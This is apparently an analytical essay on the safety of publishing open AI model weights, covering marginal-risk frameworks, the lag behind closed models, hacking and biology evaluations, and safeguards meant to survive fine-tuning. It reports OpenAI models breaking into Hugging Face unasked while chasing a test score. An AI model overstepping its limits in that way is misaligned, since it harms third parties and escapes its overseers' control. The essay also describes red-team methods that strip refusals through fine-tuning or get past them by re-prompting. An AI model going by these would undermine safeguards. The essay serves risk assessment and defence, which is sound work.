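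An Astral Codex Ten essay presents a less alarming view of bioterrorism. Terrorists have so far had little success with biological attacks. The median death toll in the non-state attacks listed on Wikipedia is zero, and classic agents such as anthrax and ricin don't scale to mass killing. The essay also argues that AI should make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. It predicts that governments will react harshly to the first small attack, so it sees little point in putting political effort into a ban now. It acknowledges, however, that attacks are so rare and AI improves so fast that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning.

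Another problem with waiting for a warning is that a government can forbid new releases after the first attack, but the model used in the attack, and every equally capable open model, will already be on people's computers. The essay's plan works if the first model that helps with a small attack is still far from helping with a large one. Nobody knows how wide that gap is. Amodei wants tests before release to settle such questions. That is sensible where a test can be done, but testing a model's biological knowledge is little help in estimating how many people would try to use that knowledge.

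### Research that needs the weights

Outsiders who can only prompt a closed model can still look for biased answers, try to get around its refusals or measure how well it writes code. Some safety research, however, needs the weights or something close to them.

Published weights help independent researchers do safety work such as interpretability, which tries to work out from a model's internal calculations why it gives an answer and whether it is hiding something. Researchers can also test what a model could do after somebody modifies it. Some abilities appear only with further training, so evaluators need to be able to fine-tune the model freely, as Seger and colleagues explain. Researchers also need to modify models to develop safeguards that survive tampering. A downloaded copy stays the same, whereas nobody can repeat an experiment on a hosted model after the company has replaced it.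 According to Casper and colleagues, the release of DeepSeek's R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier.

Seger and colleagues think other arrangements could provide much of this. A developer can let selected auditors download the weights, or offer researchers an interface that gives them more freedom to fine-tune the model. It can also pay members of the public to report problems. OpenAI tried this with ChatGPT, offering $20,000 in credits, and received more than 1,500 submissions, though few of them contained anything new to the company.

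The weakness of all these arrangements is that the developer decides who gets access. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory could choose a "friendly" auditor, and suggest that governments make audits compulsory. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved. These groups may well do an excellent job, but other researchers can't check the prototype for themselves. Nobody needs the developer's permission to examine an open model, and this independence is perhaps the best safety argument for open weights.

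The signatories go further and compare open models with open-source software, which has often become more secure because many people inspect the code. Seger and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, doubt this comparison. Publishing a flaw helps defenders most when attackers would have found it anyway and a good fix can reach everyone quickly. The table summarizes the differences they see between software and AI models.

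| | Ordinary software | Advanced AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws without publication | Easy, so attackers often know already | Harder, so publication helps attackers more |
| Developing a fix | Usually quick | Often slow and expensive |
| Effect of the fix | Usually removes the flaw | Often only reduces it |
| Spreading the fix | Automatic updates | No way to make users adopt it |

The software column is a little too optimistic, since Seger and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that developers who build on open-source software fail to install updates more often than not. But the main difference is real. A programmer can read a faulty line of code and correct it, while a researcher who opens a model's weights finds billions of numbers and usually has no training data to show where an unwanted behavior came from.

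It is also unclear how capable an open model has to be to be useful to researchers. If last year's model is good enough for most interpretability work, the case for publishing this year's is weaker. But if worrying behaviour appears only in the most capable models, researchers need the models that are riskiest to publish. So scrutiny is a good reason to have open models, but not necessarily to publish every model.

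### Models with flaws of their own

So far the danger has mostly come from people who misuse a model. A model can also be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developer did not intend. While trying to do well on a test, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. OpenAI describes them as "hyperfocused" on finding the solution.

OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the prototype and withdrew its researchers' access. If the weights had been public, everyone with a copy would have had to make that decision separately, and some would surely have kept the model because it was so good at hacking. The flaw would also have reached products that others had built on the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies that build on open weights inherit their weaknesses. The original developer can't push a correction to those companies.

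Several teams often work on an open model before it reaches a user. One compresses it, another fine-tunes it, and a third builds it into an app, perhaps in another country. Casper and colleagues warn that any of these teams could add a hidden harmful behaviour, and that it would be hard to establish afterwards who was responsible. Fewer people have the chance to alter a closed model, though its developer can still make mistakes.

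Supporters of openness reasonably reply that more people can look for misalignment in an open model, so they may find it earlier, and that closed laboratories have not solved the problem either, as Astral Codex Ten notes. The essay adds that if those laboratories did solve it, their lead of about six months over open models would give them time to prepare for dangerous open models, with help from safe and more capable AI. Most people who download a model also lack the computing power to develop it into a stronger one.

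The argument that the closed laboratories' lead gives time to respond to new dangers has weakened since August, because the best open model is now only about two months behind by Raschka's measure. Even if unreleased models extend that lead somewhat, it leaves very little time to notice a danger and persuade a government to act, let alone prepare a defence.

### Dependence on a few companies

The signatories also see a danger in the alternative. If a few companies provide all the advanced AI, they write, the result is "a small number of single points of failure". An outage or a bad decision at one company could then affect hospitals, banks and government offices at once. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists fewer single points of failure and a wider distribution of power among the benefits of open weights.

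Anthropic's customers experienced something like this when a US order of June 2026 led the company to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. The suspension was brief, but the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says it confirmed Europe's fears about depending on American AI. *Dependence Day?* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, treats it as a sign that such cut-offs were becoming normal. The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes a similar debate in India.

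American companies also took precautions. According to Tom's Hardware, Alex Stamos, security chief of the start-up Corridor, said companies were hurrying to sign backup contracts with foreign providers of open-weight models. These contracts spread the risk but add another supplier that could fail.

Open weights don't guarantee variety. Lambert and Brand found that most new modified models in early 2026 were based on Alibaba's Qwen. No government can switch off all of these models at once, but a hidden flaw in Qwen could appear in thousands of products with different names.

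The debate is also about who should have power over AI. Brookings warns that a few dominant closed companies could capture their regulators and get rules that keep out competitors. Astral Codex Ten says open weights could determine whether people enter the age of advanced AI as free farmers or "corporate serfs". Seger and colleagues would rather distribute control through democratic oversight of AI companies. That would let the public influence a model without giving criminals access to its weights, but it depends on governments overseeing companies well, and people who distrust governments will not see it as much of a substitute for open weights.

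Amodei also fears concentrated power, but his main worry is an authoritarian state with the strongest AI. He thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military and security services. If he is right, open models can protect people against dependence on a supplier, but they do little against a government that keeps a better model for itself.

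The argument from independence is strongest for countries without large data centres. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research that divides the world into a "Compute North" with chips suitable for training, a "Compute South" with chips for running models, and a "Compute Desert" with neither in its public clouds. China and the United States together have 49 cloud regions with graphics chips, and the rest of the world has 52. A country in the Compute Desert can't train a capable model, but it can send its citizens' data to a foreign company or download a smaller open model and adapt it on ordinary servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites adapting models to minority languages as an example of what open weights make possible.

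Poorer countries that rely on hosted AI send their data abroad, and their supplier can cut them off. Lower prices solve neither problem, but one objection is that hosted AI is getting so cheap that these countries will soon have no need for their own. Gomes reports that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

Gomes also claims that restrictions could make the world less safe, because people would turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and unsupervised providers. The evidence for this is weak. It includes a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity managers, 69% of whom knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. The survey shows that office workers ignore company rules, but not what a ministry or a hospital would do if it could no longer download a model.

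The models these countries need and the models people like Amodei fear overlap less than the debate suggests. Conventional servers can run only fairly small models, while the worst fears are about the most capable ones. A limit on publishing the most capable models would leave a school or clinic in the Compute Desert with most of what it can run today. It would do more harm to middle-sized countries that have some data centres and want a replacement ready in case they lose access to a model like Fable 5, because a small model would be a poor replacement. Small models also keep improving, so in a few years a country that is content with harmless ones today may be running a model that others would rather not have published.

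## How much risk a release adds

Because a release is permanent, a developer or regulator has to estimate the danger beforehand. Most estimates concern marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. A model that explains how anthrax spreads adds little if an encyclopedia explains it equally well.

### Six steps and a choice of baseline

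Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating marginal risk, which they adapted from the way computer security specialists analyse threats:

1. Say who might misuse the model, how they would do it and what resources they have.
2. Describe how serious the problem already is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
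4. Look for evidence that open models make the problem worse in spite of those defences.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the added harm.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to sexual images made of people without their consent. Photoshop had long made this possible, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already used older methods to produce more than 100,000 such images of women. Open image models still made the problem considerably worse. Anyone could fine-tune one to depict a particular person, then share it with people who had no editing skills. The models also ran on phones and laptops, so nobody could realistically stop them from spreading.

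Kapoor and colleagues, however, rated the added risk as low for software that searches for security vulnerabilities. Attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the same tools to find the vulnerabilities first, and the researchers knew of no case in which an attacker had succeeded with an open model. In giving this rating, they assumed that defenders would keep their better access to such tools and that improved models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders.

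That rating is now out of date. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that researchers had used GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.ai, to turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. This was research rather than criminal use, but it is the kind of evidence that was missing in 2024.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the steps in their framework and found six incomplete. Those six may still be right about the danger, but they don't show that open models add to it. A lack of evidence for added risk doesn't show that a model is safe. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't cover dangers nobody has thought of and doesn't weigh the risks of a release against the benefits.

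The hardest part of estimating the added risk is choosing what to compare the model with. An open model that gives a beginner some help with growing a virus may add a lot of risk compared with a search engine but only a little compared with the best open model already available. If the comparison is with a closed model, the added risk depends on that model's safeguards. The open model provides help that the closed one withholds if its safeguards work, but it may add nothing if the beginner can get around them.

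Kapoor and colleagues allow different baselines, including hypothetical ones, so people with an interest in the answer can pick a convenient one. An open developer that trails the frontier will rarely find added risk if it compares its model with the strongest closed model and assumes that attackers can bypass that model's safeguards. A critic can make the same open model look alarming by comparing it with the information in a library.

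The risk a release adds also depends on which attacker developers assume. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave this assumption vague and should describe the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they run any tests. Open weights add little for a state that can train its own model or, if the model is very large, for someone who can't afford the hardware to run it. The attackers who gain most have resources between these two extremes.

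### Ten acceptable releases

Comparing each model with the open models already available has another drawback, because every release raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack in a given year is 1%, and a regulator lets developers publish any model that adds no more than 0.5 percentage points to the risk from existing models. Ten developers then each publish a model that adds 0.4 points. Every release meets the limit, but together they raise the yearly chance of an attack to 5%.

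| Release | Chance before | Chance after | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| 2nd | 1.4% | 1.8% | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 5th | 2.6% | 3.0% | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 10th | 4.6% | 5.0% | 0.4 points | 4.0 points |

All ten releases pass, and the chance of an attack is now five times as high. The regulator would have refused a single model that added four percentage points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk add up even when each release looks acceptable on its own.

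The regulator could instead compare every model with the situation at the start. That would stop the second release, because 0.8 is more than 0.5. But the second developer could fairly complain that its model adds no more risk than the first one did. Refusing the tenth model would also achieve little, because the nine already released would keep the chance at 4.6%.

A limit on the total risk makes more sense. If the regulator accepts a total risk of 3%, the first five releases use up the whole allowance, and more can follow only if defences improve. But this rewards whoever publishes first, and it works only if the limit also binds developers in other countries. The regulator would also need to know the chance of a rare event to within a fraction of a percentage point, and nobody knows it that precisely.

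### How dangerous could gpt-oss become?

In practice, developers compare test scores. OpenAI did so before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Its researchers tried to build the most dangerous version of the model themselves, a method that *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls malicious fine-tuning. Testing only the finished model would mainly have measured how often it refused harmful requests, and an attacker can remove refusals.

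They assumed an attacker who had technical experts, good infrastructure for further training and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and a reward strengthens the tendencies behind the better ones. Rewarding the model for answering harmful requests reduced refusals to almost zero without damaging its other abilities.

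They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. For biology, they had the model practise searching the web and answering expert questions. They also trained gpt-oss to find mistakes that o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, had inserted into laboratory procedures. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text.

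Wallace and colleagues compared the biology version of gpt-oss with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They also tested a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent a closed model whose safeguards an attacker has bypassed. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. It was generally the best of the open models, though often by a small margin. Human experts were better at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

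Training the model for hacking barely helped. It still scored below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and neither model completed any scenario in five simulated networks without hints. Many of its failures came mostly from poor time management, trouble with tools and abandoning promising approaches, rather than from a lack of security knowledge.

An internal safety group at OpenAI concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability. In biology, that label means a model could give beginners meaningful help with creating known threats. The level was not far off, though, since OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology the month before.

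OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how outsiders reviewed the method. The testing organisations METR and SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang received an early draft, unpublished details of the data and methods, and an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. For example, it added training data on laboratory mistakes and created a new test from procedures that experts had used themselves and that were not available online. SecureBio also tested the fine-tuned model and found that it was generally ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 but less reliable than o3.

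OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the three other open models in the comparison, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. Other choices may have led OpenAI to underestimate the danger. The training sets were small, the software around the model was basic, and the researchers did not try putting back the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the biology questions were harmless substitutes for the tasks an attacker would face.

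The tests also illustrate the baseline problem. When SecureBio did its work, R1-0528 was the strongest open model available for comparison. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out before OpenAI finished testing, and OpenAI concluded, partly from their scores, that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The marginal risk of gpt-oss therefore fell within weeks because competitors released these models. Wallace and colleagues recognized that this effect could become a problem and urged developers to consider absolute risk as well.

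Even a careful test of this kind can't rule out danger. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

### Turning an estimate into a decision

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai released in November 2026, adds options between the two OpenAI had, publishing and not publishing. Under the framework, a developer first considers how people will run the model, who might misuse it and what the model would enable them to do. It then judges whether society could cope with the result. Better screening of DNA orders, for example, could make it acceptable to release a model that would otherwise be too dangerous.

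Under the framework, developers should test the most dangerous version of the model that a well-resourced attacker could make, an approach adopted from OpenAI. They should also compare the model with existing tools and closed models. A model more capable than the best closed models needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one that is far behind them needs only simplified tests. The developer then puts the release into one of three zones.

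| Zone | Judgement | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even if somebody removes the safeguards | Publish the weights with documentation, and keep track of reported problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra precautions | Release in stages, restrict access to vetted users, or offer hosted access while evaluating a release of the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a line for unacceptable harm | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

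Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. A developer can't monitor the users of published weights, so a yellow rating often means delaying their release. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

Epoch AI later used the same model to attack Firefox, which shows that a staged release can end with a capable hacking tool in public hands. Z.ai may still have been right to publish it, because the framework allows for some risk and defenders can use the model too. The outcome also depends on who applies the framework, and Z.ai, which helped write it, applies it to its own products. Because the framework relies on an overall judgement instead of a formula, two developers could put the same model in different zones without either breaking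 the rules.

Another difficulty is that the framework ties the acceptable level of capability to the resilience of the society that receives the model, but a published model reaches every society at once, including those with old software and few security staff. To address small increases in risk that add up across releases, under the framework, developers should periodically review whether earlier releases have changed the right threshold. This is sensible, but no single developer is responsible for the total risk.

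### Measuring the lag

Both the baseline and the amount of testing depend on how far a model is behind the closed frontier. Raschka measured this gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro as the time since a closed model first reached the same score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the same method for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that score.

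The 3.4-month figure measures how long ago closed models reached the open model's level of capability, not how long open models will take to catch up with the newest closed one. The best closed model in June, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. If open models needed another six months to reach 60, people preparing for that level of capability would have six months, not 3.4. The two figures are equal only if open models keep improving at the pace that closed models did.

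The measured lag between open and closed models also depends heavily on the choice of tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, evaluated the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen for its own report, the model matched closed models from about two months earlier. On its own tests, CAISI found a lag of about eight months. CAISI's figure is more believable because it had committed to its list of tests in advance and some of them were not public.

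CAISI combines the results of many tests with a method from educational testing, where it helps to compare students who have answered questions of different difficulty. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and then finds the values that best fit the results, using this formula for the probability of success:

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

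*How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 sets of tests, also found a longer lag on private tests, at 8 to 10 months compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models to public tests or let the questions get into the training data. Closed developers can do this too, so the difference suggests that open developers do it more or benefit more from it.

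### The British cyber study

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is the most detailed public study of the lag in a dangerous field. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on short hacking tasks and on longer attacks in simulated networks.

The 70 short tasks covered skills such as finding vulnerabilities and breaking encryption. Eighteen were suitable for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and eight for experts with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months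 before it.

The main long test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 also kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model even when it was new.

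AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months from these results. It had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open models from January to September 2025.

The open models were also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek's model, although each would probably get less far. On short tasks that both models being compared always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may vary.

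Safeguards hardly hindered the researchers. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a short task, but they overcame the refusals by asking again a few times.

AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it was easier to attack than a well-protected company's network. When a model stalled, the researchers couldn't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long task. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It does not claim to know whether open models will soon match the unusually large advances of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

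UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. On the multi-step attack test "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

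A one-in-ten success rate is more worrying if an attacker can keep trying, because the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In a real network, though, failed attempts may alert the defenders. The joint team concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access.

Kimi K3 was further behind at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a vulnerability. It never took full control of the program when tested on 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest closed models did so in 20 cases on average. The security company Irregular got similarly mixed results in separate tests. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 solved some long tasks of a kind closed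 models had first solved only a few months earlier, but the best closed models were more reliable.

### Different fields, different lags

We can't infer a model's lag in biology, or even in general ability, from its lag in hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability matched that of a closed model from December 2025, a lag of six months, while its hacking ability matched that of one from February 2026, a lag of four months.

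Epoch AI's figures suggest the opposite. It estimated an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, its latest general estimate. For hacking, however, it found a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. The table shows how much the estimates vary.

| Source and date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking, several open models | 6 to 10 months |
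| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields combined | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all fields combined | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, simulated network | Just under 7 months |
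| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Assembling furniture from photographs | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 2 months |

Some of this variation is real. Open developers may concentrate on programming because customers pay for it, and distillation may help more in some fields than in others. But the figures also cover different models and months, and each organisation uses its own tests. So the two-month lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't show that open models have closed most of the gap in hacking since July, though it isn't safe to assume that they haven't.

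There is no comparable series of measurements for biology. The gpt-oss tests provide one rough data point, because the fine-tuned model came close to o3, which OpenAI had released about four months earlier. But OpenAI used its own training methods to get that result, and one model from 2025 is weak evidence of the lag today.

### Time to prepare

AISI argues that the lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to find and fix their weaknesses with a closed model before an open one offers attackers similar abilities without the safeguards. By AISI's figures, the lag was 4 to 7 months in the summer of 2026.

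The argument depends on defenders getting access to the closed model and on attackers not getting around its safeguards in the meantime. Defenders also have to be able to use that time. A browser company can fix a vulnerability in days, but a hospital may run old equipment that nobody updates. The Firefox attacks show that even the short delay between writing a fix and delivering it can be enough for an attacker, so shortening it is one of the more useful things a software company can do before the next open model arrives.

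Amodei expects defences in biology to take years, so a lag long enough to protect a well-run software company might leave a health service almost as exposed as before. It would therefore be reasonable to accept a shorter lag for hacking than for biology, even though the evidence on biology is much thinner.

A regulator could also lengthen the period by delaying a release. If the lag is four months, a three-month delay gives defenders seven months, as long as no rival publishes an equally capable model first.

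## Safeguards meant to survive release

A developer can also try to make the model itself safer before publishing it. Monitoring, account bans and separate filters can't restrain someone who runs a downloaded copy, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights. Refusals trained into the weights are easy to remove, but it is harder to teach a model something it never learned.

Developers can also build a watermark into the weights, such as an unusual response to a particular input or a faint pattern in the numbers. Casper and colleagues describe how watermarks can help investigators identify a model and follow its spread. A watermark doesn't prevent harm, so developers also need safeguards that withstand fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues think no safeguard can withstand unlimited fine-tuning, so the realistic aim is to make harmful changes expensive.

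### Making a finished model hard to change

Researchers first tried to protect models after their main training. Unlearning methods train a model a little more so that it loses a particular skill. One of the better ones, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal calculations when it processes text on a forbidden subject.

In 2024, researchers published a more ambitious method called TAR. During training, a simulated adversary fine-tunes the model to restore the harmful skill, and the method then adjusts the weights so that the next attempt restores less of it. After many rounds, fine-tuning by a real adversary should restore little of the skill.

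*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that two later studies found TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. The paper left TAR out of its own experiments because it was expensive and delicate to run.

Other methods fared little better. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But Casper and colleagues found that even the best defences last only several hundred steps (individual adjustments of the weights) when other researchers attack them. One likely reason is that the researchers who build a defence train the model against a narrow range of attacks, so a different attack gets through. Another is that this training may change only how the model uses its knowledge, without removing the knowledge itself, so a little more training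 can undo that change.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If knowledge is hard to remove, a developer might do better to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues, who worked mainly at the research group EleutherAI and at AISI, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models differed mainly in what the researchers had removed from the data. They targeted biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself, so they could study the problem without handling the most dangerous material.

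The filter has two stages. A program first searches the training documents for terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. A small classifier then reads the rest to separate the worrying documents from ordinary biology. Filtering takes less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

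O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For the main part of training, they skipped the classifier and dropped everything the word list caught, about 8% of the documents. For the final 50 billion tokens, they compared using the word list alone, which removed 9.4% of the documents, with adding the classifier, which reduced this to 5%.

The researchers measured the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test. Always picking the longest answer got 46% of the questions right, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among four answers, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge,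 common sense and reading.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, training them for up to 10,000 steps on up to 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by earlier methods. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. Filtering may therefore hold up when people adapt a model for harmless purposes too.

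A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. On 1,000 new questions, the filtered models answered well when given the relevant passage. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood testers who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model. That argument is fair for a single fact, but less so for a project that involves finding and combining dozens of papers. Human experts search better than beginners, and the same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test in large models.

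(Stephen Casper and Kyle O'Brien are the first two authors of both papers, so the favourable view of filtering in the later one is not an independent endorsement.)

It is also unclear how well the result applies to the models people worry about. The filtered models were small, weak even for their size, and not trained to hold a conversation. A much larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from harmless text, or learn more from the few dangerous documents a filter misses. Filters also have to work in many languages.

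The one prominent attempt on a stronger open model had discouraging results. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had filtered gpt-oss's training data for "hazardous biosecurity knowledge", reusing filters from GPT-4o. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's own tests as evidence that this filtering was ineffective. Developers seldom publish how much data they removed, so outsiders can't easily tell why one filter works and another doesn't.

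Filtering training data seems to work best on a whole field of technical knowledge. It does much less to prevent general tendencies, such as being abusive or willing to help with crimes, because these don't require rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about the dangerous subjects to the training data. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the test, perhaps because the fake documents still taught them the vocabulary.

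### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot applied a similar idea to hacking in October 2026, with a model about 400 times as large. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so Moonshot did not train from scratch, whereas O'Brien and colleagues did. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed security-related material at two later stages, from the mid-training data and the reinforcement learning tasks. It kept the general programming tasks.

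Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts, which allows a direct comparison. In Moonshot's test, a model gets the code of a real program, such as the Linux kernel, with a recently disclosed vulnerability and a short hint. It has three attempts to write an attack that takes control of the program. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

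| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

When Moonshot removed the material about hacking, the share of tasks that the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But this took away less than 10 of the 57 percentage points that the model would otherwise have gained over K3, so the extra training still made it far better at hacking.

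Whether this counts as success depends on the goal. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reported. The company added that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. A small reduction can be enough to meet that goal. The reduction also put the model below DeepSeek's on this test, whereas the version without the cuts would have scored above DeepSeek's. A company with old software and a small security team has less reason for reassurance, because anyone can now download a model that solves four in five of these tasks.

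K3.1 Pro seems to have lost little ordinary ability from the cuts. It scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Measuring the loss properly would require a score for the version without the cuts.

Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology. A model that understands how a program works already partly understands how to break it, and defenders need much the same skills as attackers. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check old code that nobody else reviews. Heavier filtering would have made K3.1 Pro worse at that too. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between useful and harmful skills among the unsolved problems.

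### Removable modules

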